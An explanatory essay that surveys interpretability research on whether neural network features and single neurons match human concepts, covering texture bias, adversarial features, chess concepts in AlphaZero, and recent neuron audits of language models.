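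The two views also imply different ways to steer a model. If a feature detects a whole concept, turning it up should produce more of that concept. But turning up a feature that covers only a short stretch of a curve pushes the activation off the curve, into a region where activations rarely fall, so it is better to change several features together. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is why steering with single SAE features often works poorly. When they instead moved activations between the average positions for neighbouring values, the outputs changed smoothly.

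The two descriptions can also lead to different predictions about how a calculation works. With one list of detectors for the character count and another for the line width, the model would need a table of which pairs should trigger a line break. With the curve, one rotation replaces the table. After finding the first head that rotates the curve, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there had to be others, because a single head could not produce enough curvature in the result. That prediction seems hard to make from the list of features.

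Finally, if the division of a curve into detectors is arbitrary, larger SAEs should divide it more finely, and separately trained ones should divide it in different places. Bhalla and colleagues think this explains some of the disagreement between SAEs trained on the same model. But Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count in nearly the same way, perhaps because the start of the line gives the features a fixed starting point. The detectors for that quantity, at least, seem not to be just an artifact of the method.

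It is still unclear how much of a language model has this kind of structure. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable examples beyond days, months and years, and couldn't tell whether others are rare or their method missed them. Bhalla and colleagues found more, including age, temperature and colour, by choosing concepts that vary continuously and plotting them. They also grouped SAE latents by which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other. With this method, which doesn't require choosing concepts in advance, they found a curve for how imprecise a scientific measurement is.

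## The case that learned features are not human categories

Networks can represent things people already had words for, such as weekdays, months and character counts, even if they store them in an unfamiliar format. Some researchers doubt that this is typical. They think networks learn real regularities in their data, but that many of these don't match the categories people use. If they are right, the naming claim is wrong about what networks learn, and more accurate labels would not fix it.

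A feature can fail to match a familiar category in at least three ways:

- People can describe the pattern in a phrase, but would not have expected a network to rely on it.
- People can learn the pattern from examples, but have no word for it, and a full description would be long.
- The pattern has no compact description at all. It carries information, but nothing short enough to say would let a person pick it out.

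The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 are unexpected but easy to describe. The same is true of the neuron that responds to both cats and cars if, as some researchers now suggest, it detects a V shape. Both are compatible with the weaker form of the naming claim, which requires only that features be easy to describe. A feature with no compact description would contradict it.

Unexpected patterns often come from the training data. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Tasoff, 2020) describes how Fabian Offert, then a doctoral student in media arts, used feature visualisation on image classifiers. A neuron for bees responded to alternating yellow and dark stripes, as expected. A neuron for umbrellas responded to drooping shapes, but also to human figures and cool colours, presumably because people use umbrellas on grey days. Gabriel Goh had earlier applied the method to a network that detects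 explicit images, looking for the images it rated as least explicit. Most resembled cliffs or dams. Goh guessed that the developers had used pictures of cliffs as examples of harmless images.

### Texture and shape

If an image network recognises an object by assembling its parts, as the textbook account holds, overall shape should matter most. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images in which shape and texture disagree. They used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat an elephant's skin.

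They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and showed each one to people for 0.3 seconds. Participants then picked a category, following instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, classified the same images. The table covers only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

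| | Chose shape | Chose texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the design with the curve detectors and the dog-head circuit. A network can therefore contain neurons for curves and heads and still rely mostly on texture when shape and texture conflict.

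One reason is that texture is often enough to classify an image. A network limited to patches 9 pixels wide, too small to show an object's overall shape, still has the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a random painting, leaving the shapes mostly intact. When the small-patch network was trained and tested on these images, its top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape in 81% of cases in the conflict test, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. Both had the same design, so the texture bias must have come largely from the training data.

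This mismatch is fairly mild. People can easily describe elephant skin, but they don't treat it as what makes something an elephant.

Later models relied more on shape. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported a shape share of 87% for ViT-22B, an image-recognising transformer with 22 billion parameters. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guidance from language during training makes image models rely less on texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar effect from imitating how human eyesight develops.

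The conflict test has problems, though. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that one cue often obscures the other, as in an image of a keyboard with elephant skin in which the keyboard is unrecognisable. When they asked people to identify the textures, agreement was poor (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.73 for the shapes). People may therefore have chosen shape partly because they couldn't recognise the texture. The score is also a ratio, so a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same result as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

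*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds that the conflicting texture usually covers the background as well as the object. Removing it from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images had. These problems make modest differences between models hard to interpret. They don't affect the small-patch result, which doesn't depend on conflicting images.

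### Patterns people can't see

Adversarial examples are a harder case for the naming claim, because the changes that fool the network can be too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the resulting mistakes, which researchers had mostly treated as malfunctions, come from the network responding to real patterns in the data that people can't see.

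Their definitions treat a feature as any number $f(x)$ that one can compute from an image $x$, scaled to have an average of zero. Let $y$ be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$

It is robust if this remains true after an adversary makes the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image:

$\mathbb{E}[\,\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\,] > 0$

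Suppose every cat photograph contains a faint checkerboard that makes alternate pixels 1% brighter, and every dog photograph contains the reverse. People wouldn't notice the checkerboard, but it would identify the class perfectly. An adversary who can change each pixel by 2% could turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern without changing the cat's shape. The checkerboard is therefore a useful feature but not a robust one. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

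To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say cat.
2. They changed the photograph very slightly, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They labelled it "cat".
4. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

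On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network was right 63.3% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained normally gets 95.3%. The visible content of the training images had almost nothing to do with their labels, so the network must have learned from the tiny changes. It could then recognize cats in ordinary photographs, so those photographs must contain similar patterns.

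A second version of the experiment mostly rules out the possibility that the changes may have added slight visible traces of a cat to each picture. In this version, all pictures of a given class, such as dogs, got the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from what people can see would mislabel real dogs, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

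So imperceptible patterns carry real information that networks can use. But Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some adversarial examples from which a network can't learn anything that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular network's weights.

Some non-robust features may also be easier to describe than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small pieces of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, these patterns would be unexpected, but people could still describe them.

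Researchers still don't agree on how to explain adversarial examples. The main newer proposal is superposition. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), an attack can shift one feature by slightly changing many unrelated features whose directions overlap with it, which would explain why the changes look like noise. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for this vulnerability but not necessary, so superposition adds to the older explanations without replacing them. This matters for the naming claim because, if superposition is the cause, a change that looks like meaningless noise could consist entirely of features that have names.

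*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to connect the two accounts using a toy model that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. Thirty features were strong, and the other 70, which stood for non-robust features, were 30 times weaker. When Elimadi trained the model on adversarial examples, the model dropped exactly those 70, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. With fewer features to store, there was less superposition. But small changes easily wipe out weak features, so the setup nearly guaranteed this result, and it may not hold for photographs.

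### Artefacts or knowledge

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such features are artefacts of the way networks process data or a kind of knowledge that people lack. The two possibilities can overlap. Lens flare, for example, is an artefact of the camera, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was.

Accuracy on new photographs counts in favour of knowledge, and so does the fact that different networks pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images and tested them on ordinary photographs. The designs that scored higher were also, when trained normally, fooled more often by adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50. We would expect this if the networks all rely on the same non-robust features.

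But all these networks learned to classify the same collection of photographs, which may have regularities that other images lack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested whether non-robust features are still useful under other kinds of training, such as learning to fill in missing parts of an image, and found them much less useful. On this evidence, non-robust features carry information about a dataset, but it is unclear how much of that information applies to cats in general.

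### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network can be accurate without containing the parts a person would use to describe its output. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two networks that each draw one picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position, including its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every position draws the picture. Each neuron's activations over the same positions also form a picture, which shows everything that neuron does.

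The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites from 15 images at a time and the program bred mutated versions of the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues trained the second network, which has the same layout of neurons, by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull. The two pictures are practically identical.

The two networks differ internally. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output. Gradually changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network such changes only distort the picture.

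Kumar and colleagues call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, the symmetry of the face, in separate pieces, and entangled because changing one thing also changes unrelated things.

To test whether the parts were present but spread across neurons, Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis to look at other directions, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The disorder remained, which makes this defence of features as directions less plausible, though principal components need not be the directions of the features.

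There are other reasons for caution. People chose the Picbreeder network's ancestors by eye, which may have favoured networks whose parts people find meaningful. The trained network's data included every pixel, so it never had to handle a new case, and its training didn't reward finding the symmetry.

The application to large models is mostly by analogy. One hint came from GPT-3, a 2020 language model, which correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, in three trials out of three. It could have had separate mechanisms for adding different kinds of object. Llama-3.1-8B seems to work differently, at least for addition. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in it handle months, hours and plain numbers alike.

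Fracture is also avoidable. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that learns to compress the first one's activations, and penalised the first network when its activations were hard to compress. When gradient descent trained a network to draw a butterfly with this penalty, the network's neurons followed the butterfly's structure much more closely. The penalty also let a transformer learning division modulo 97 generalise in about one-twelfth as many training steps. The penalty favours only regular activations and contains no information about wings or symmetry, yet it brought the butterfly network closer to parts a person would recognise. Some human categories may therefore be good ways for any learner to summarise the data.

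### Chess concepts without names

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because human players have a large vocabulary for the game and programs have long been stronger than any of them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network. This is some of the best evidence that a network can arrive at human categories without human examples, although a probe can't show that the network uses them.

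Other evidence suggests that learned features only partly match human categories. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The researchers interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. It could also mean that later layers keep only the information needed to choose a move.

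Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked directly for concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. The researchers searched for a direction, using as few neurons as possible, along which activations were higher throughout the continuation AlphaZero preferred than throughout those it rejected. Such a direction may represent the concept behind the preferred continuation.

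They then filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and checked whether it improved on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They counted a concept as novel only if it was easier to reconstruct from the activations produced by AlphaZero's own games than from those produced by human grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

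Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

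One puzzle illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop elsewhere, which provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to that central square. The advanced pawn leaves the opposing king slightly exposed, which several moves later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for less valuable pieces and a long-term advantage. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the grandmaster found the combination useful and "not natural". Schut and colleagues say these concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

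This is the clearest example of a pattern that people can learn but have no word for. The evidence is still thin, because the study had only four participants and no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think players at this level already look for such moves.

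### New words for machine concepts

If networks have concepts that people lack, one response is to name them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for coining new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines. They say familiar words encourage researchers to find what they expect. In 2017, for example, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling it "sentiment" suggests that it behaves like the human concept. A new word would remind people that the neuron may differ from that concept in ways nobody has checked.

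Their method gives a language model a new word by adding one vector to its vocabulary. They train only that vector, using examples of better and worse responses. One new word made the model keep to a requested length, and another made its answers more varied. A third stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, so people could use it in a prompt and see what the model produced.

Hewitt and colleagues think new words are needed because describing each new concept in a longer phrase, though perhaps possible, would be impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a description every time, and couldn't easily form words such as "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words where people can learn the concept, as in chess. It is weaker for patterns that nobody can perceive, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having a word for something doesn't mean understanding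 it.

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), trained a new word that made Google's Gemma model answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, the list included "lack". The paper calls such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect the model much as the new word does, although people see no connection. Only the association between "lack" and short answers is unfamiliar here, since answering in one sentence is a behaviour people can describe in ordinary words.

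### Abstract words in language models

Language models might share human concepts more closely than a chess program does, because they learn from human writing. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested this with abstract words. When psychologists ask people what comes to mind for a word such as "art", the answers may include a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers gave 21 language models the same task, using 293 nouns from an earlier study of people, and sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and word associations.

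The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. To see whether the models also treated individual words differently, Chlapanis and colleagues correlated the models' use of each category with people's across all the words. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. The best model reached about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. A second experiment with different words gave 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models did not do reliably better. Another language model sorted the answers into categories, but the result hardly changed when people re-sorted some of them.

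The gap nearly disappeared when models rated words directly on dimensions such as colour or emotion, with the best model coming within about 0.1 of the human level. In two Gemma models, sparse autoencoders also found features that tracked some of these dimensions, and steering with those features produced more answers of the matching kind. So the models seem to represent the human categories but use them differently when answering freely. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that the models have learned features outside those categories.

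### Do different learners find the same categories?

The best general argument for the naming claim is that many categories come from the structure of the world, so any capable learner should find them. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls one version of this the natural abstraction hypothesis. He proposes that most things have compact summaries of the information that matters far away, and that people and many other kinds of learner end up using these summaries as concepts. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas affect distant things, while the exact position of each molecule makes almost no difference to them. The human chess concepts in AlphaZero fit the hypothesis well, as do the curve detectors that appear in many image networks.

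In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It predicts that as models improve, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. To measure this, the researchers found each item's nearest neighbours in two models and counted how many were the same. More capable language models matched image models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, mention newer work suggesting that the convergence is local, with models matching in which items are close neighbours but less in the overall arrangement.

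Models could converge strongly with one another without converging on human categories. In the study of abstract words, the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, perhaps because they had learned from similar text. Adversarial examples that fool one image network often fool others, which suggests that networks can share features that people can't see. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between machine and human categories to widen once machines surpass people, because people can't yet have words for things they don't know how to do.

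Work on the brain gives more support to the weaker form of the naming claim. Lad and colleagues tried to describe 438 individual neurons in macaque V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, and 205 in V4, a later stage. They used a "digital twin", a network trained to predict each neuron's response to any image. A language model read captions of the images that most activated each neuron and wrote a short description of what those images had in common. An image generator then drew new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

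In both V1 and V4, the new pictures drove about 96% of neurons above the level that only the top 5% of natural images reach. Randomly chosen images did this for about 10% of neurons. The descriptions ranged from edges at a certain angle in V1 to combinations of shape, colour and texture in V4. Few people would have a single word for such a combination, but a phrase was enough to generate a picture of it.

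A description that makes a neuron respond strongly may still leave out other things it responds to. The tests also used predicted responses, not new recordings from monkeys. Words worked less well for describing what suppresses a neuron's response. Pictures drawn from descriptions of suppressing images pushed 97.6% of V4 neurons into the lowest 5% of their responses, but only 56% of V1 neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that some V1 features may be too fine-grained for language to express.

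## Whether single neurons or combinations are the right unit

Much of the doubt about single neurons goes back to InceptionV1, the image network that contains the curve detectors and the dog-head circuit. One of its neurons, number 55 in layer 4e, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nobody could see why a network would group the two, and the neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity.

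A second oddity in the same network seemed to explain the first. The car detector that Olah and colleagues described, which responds to windows above wheels, sends its signal to several neurons in the next layer that looked like dog detectors. They took this as a sign of superposition, meaning that the network had spread the car feature over neurons that also detect other things, and later neurons could recover it from the right combination.

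In an invented example, neurons A and B together represent three features. Cats activate both neurons, cars activate only A, and pianos activate only B. Three later neurons each respond to a different combination.

| Input | A | B | Cat: ReLU(A + B − 1) | Car: ReLU(A − B) | Piano: ReLU(B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Piano | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
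| Car and piano | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The readings go wrong only when a car and a piano appear together, because that looks the same as a cat. In a network like this, the question of what A detects has no good answer. Superposition would show up in the weights, where the car neuron has a positive weight from A and a negative weight from B to cancel out the cats.

Single neurons looked even less promising as units in language models. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and measured how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activations. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. This result and the median rating of 0 out of 14 in Bricken and colleagues' study convinced many researchers that they had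 to decompose a network's activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before they could study the network.

### V shapes and faces turned to the camera

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, had started the OpenAI audit and helped find the car circuit. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis and blames the confusion on weak tools and problems with InceptionV1's design.

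Nick Cammarata's new explanation of the cat-and-car neuron is that it detects V shapes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, reports that fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round things such as balls and wheels push its activation below zero. Cammarata found this by adjusting feature visualisation so that the optimised images activate the network as real photographs do, and by looking at what suppresses the neuron as well as what activates it. The older method tended to add whiskers and fur to images because the training data contain so many cats and dogs.

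Cammarata similarly thinks the "dog detectors" in the car circuit respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as in many dog photographs and in a front view of a car. Their signal then goes to both the car and the dog classifiers. He also says that no later neuron uses the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden, and that he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure.

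The V-shape explanation is much better than a list such as "cats and cars" because it makes predictions about things nobody had in mind, such as fireboats. The lack of a second circuit also matters because researchers inferred so much from the first. Still, two corrected examples don't show that other puzzling neurons have equally good explanations. In the early layers of the same network, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used an SAE to split some polysemantic neurons into narrower features. 雷峰网 reports that Cammarata found SAE features several times broader than the original neurons. Both findings can be true, since an SAE may split some neurons well and still learn many features that are too broad.

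### Retraining the image network

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with design changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original. In the new version, he reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found them readable at every size. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, single neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things.

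雷峰网 describes a harsher version of this test. Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still interpretable, but each covered a wider range of features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced the family of ten curve detectors, and two neurons for round shapes replaced a more varied set.

This is decent evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't automatically lead to arbitrary mixtures. But an image classifier is a fairly easy case. The last layer of InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons and the network has to distinguish 1,000 categories, so there is about one neuron per category, and each category already has a name. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues also showed that rare features matter most to the superposition hypothesis, whereas curves and circles appear in most photographs. A language model has to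 handle a very large number of people, places and phrases that each come up rarely. The design changes also complicate the argument, because if a network becomes readable only after somebody improves its design, the original readings of the old network may have been partly right.

Cammarata answers that even the old design isn't arbitrary. When he retrained it and tracked the neurons that were hardest to interpret, they had also begun to detect things similar to what they already detected.

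### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

He calls this process recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts detecting something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who saw only the trained neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem unrelated.

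A chain of related things can lead almost anywhere. One example in 雷峰网's article starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and spreads to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and broccoli. Each step is plausible, but somebody with enough imagination could probably connect any two objects this way, so a story made up after the fact would be worth very little.

Watching the neuron during training is better because it lets us observe the order of the steps. Even so, it's hard to say how much evidence a convincing chain provides without knowing how often people find a plausible one when the examples come from two neurons picked at random.

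### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, a modern open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. Around 7% combine two related jobs, and he and his colleagues can't yet explain the last 2–4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

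A pole is one side of a neuron, positive or negative. The simple neurons in the digit network use a single weighted sum, but those in many current language models multiply two:

$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$

Here $h$ is the vector from the residual stream, $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate. If it is near zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing. If $g \cdot h$ is 2 and $u \cdot h$ is −3, the activation is 1.76 × −3, or about −5.3. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed output vector $w$ to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one. The two poles can therefore serve different functions. Counting them separately is sensible, but it favors the claim that single neurons are the right unit, since a neuron with two unrelated poles counts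 as two successes.

The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the 90% figure from 2026 measure different things. OpenAI's audit tested whether a short explanation could account for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activations. The new audit tests whether a pole has one main function. Even for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the best-studied neurons in the field, curves and imperfect curves account for only about 55% of the output. The models and the explanation tools have also changed.

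Cammarata acknowledges that much depends on the activation threshold. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so whether it has one function or several depends on whether weak activations count. When he considered only strong activations, in small samples that he had examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think it matters much whether people settle on a single score.

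The Titanic neuron also shows how a tool can miss a connection. Some of its activations seemed unrelated to the ship until somebody noticed that the next word was "boat". The tool had analyzed only the preceding text, but the neuron helped predict what came next.

### How many neurons a task needs

One practical reason to prefer SAEs was that they seemed to give much smaller circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds when one compares the right numbers. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard grammar task in which, for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

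The procedure goes as follows:

1. Take 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and estimate how much each neuron contributes to the model's preference for the correct verb.
2. Keep the neurons with the highest estimates as the circuit.
3. On 40 new pairs, set every other neuron to its average activation and measure how much of the preference survives.
4. Do the reverse, averaging out only the circuit.

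The third step gives the circuit's faithfulness. Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one:

$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. The fourth step gives what the paper calls completeness, from the same formula with the circuit removed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. To take invented numbers, suppose the full model's preference is 5 and averaging everything leaves 1. A circuit that gives 4.8 by itself has a faithfulness of 3.8/4, or 0.95. If the model's preference falls to 1.2 without the circuit, the completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05.

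About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, as few as with SAE features. Arora and colleagues attribute the earlier poor results for neurons to two choices. Previous comparisons had used the output of the MLP layer, which adds together the weighted outputs of all its neurons, and a less accurate way of estimating each neuron's contribution. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate estimation method closed the rest of the gap with SAE features.

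The first finding is unsurprising, because the nonlinear function acts on the neurons and not on the layer's output. It also means that some of the evidence against neurons as the right unit did not concern neurons.

However, a small circuit doesn't show that its neurons have one job each. In the example with cats, cars and pianos, two neurons are enough for recognising cars, and both are polysemantic. The 200 neurons could all take part in hundreds of other tasks that the grammar test doesn't cover. The paper gives some evidence against this from a second task, naming the capital of the state that a city is in. Small sets of neurons correspond to steps such as working out the state, and steering those neurons changes the answer.

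### How many neurons a token needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) looks at everything a model does instead of one task. The paper, which Cammarata co-wrote, is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

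For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, the measure of error used in training, rose by only 2.9%. So although most neurons have some activation on most tokens, the model's performance depends mostly on the strong activations, which are also the ones that make sense to people. If the weak ones had been important, a neat description of the strong ones would have left out most of what the neuron does.

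The figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests whether it holds more widely, using 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons each model has to keep if loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share of neurons kept falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept rises about twentyfold. The same thing happens in the other families of dense models (those without experts).

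| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The original 92.2% figure also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's one shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and lowers the share to 12%.

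Expert neurons look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. The router may also account for part of this, since it sorts the tokens before they reach an expert. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. That check hasn't covered the model Goodfire used, where routing depends less on which token is being processed.

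These numbers are evidence against the idea that neurons give a simple description of a large model. Accounting for nearly all of what Gemma 3's largest model does with one token takes more than a quarter of a million activations. The numbers are weaker evidence on whether each neuron has a single function. A larger model may represent more about each token because it knows more. The falling share would be expected if extra neurons let the model specialise, but a network with superposition could show the same trend.

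### Describing a neuron and testing the description

Tigges and colleagues studied what the strong activations do by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron in each context and which later ones use its output. They grouped the results into modes, each a distinct role. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron's main mode concerns Colorado, and a rare second mode concerns tornadoes.

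This changes the definition of polysemanticity. Two texts with nothing obvious in common belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. That is reasonable, since the neuron's role is what matters for explaining the network. But a neuron can then have one job under this definition and several under the older one, without either count being wrong.

The researchers then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested it in three ways. First, another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Second, they removed the neuron, which made the original model's predictions worse, and put back activations that a model had simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Third, a model used the description to write new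 passages, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second result is the most convincing because it depends on roughly correct activations for each token and on how the network uses them, though it covers only the range in which the neuron is strongly active. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a description such as "place names in the American West" would separate texts about Colorado from random passages very well even if the neuron ignored Utah and Nevada.

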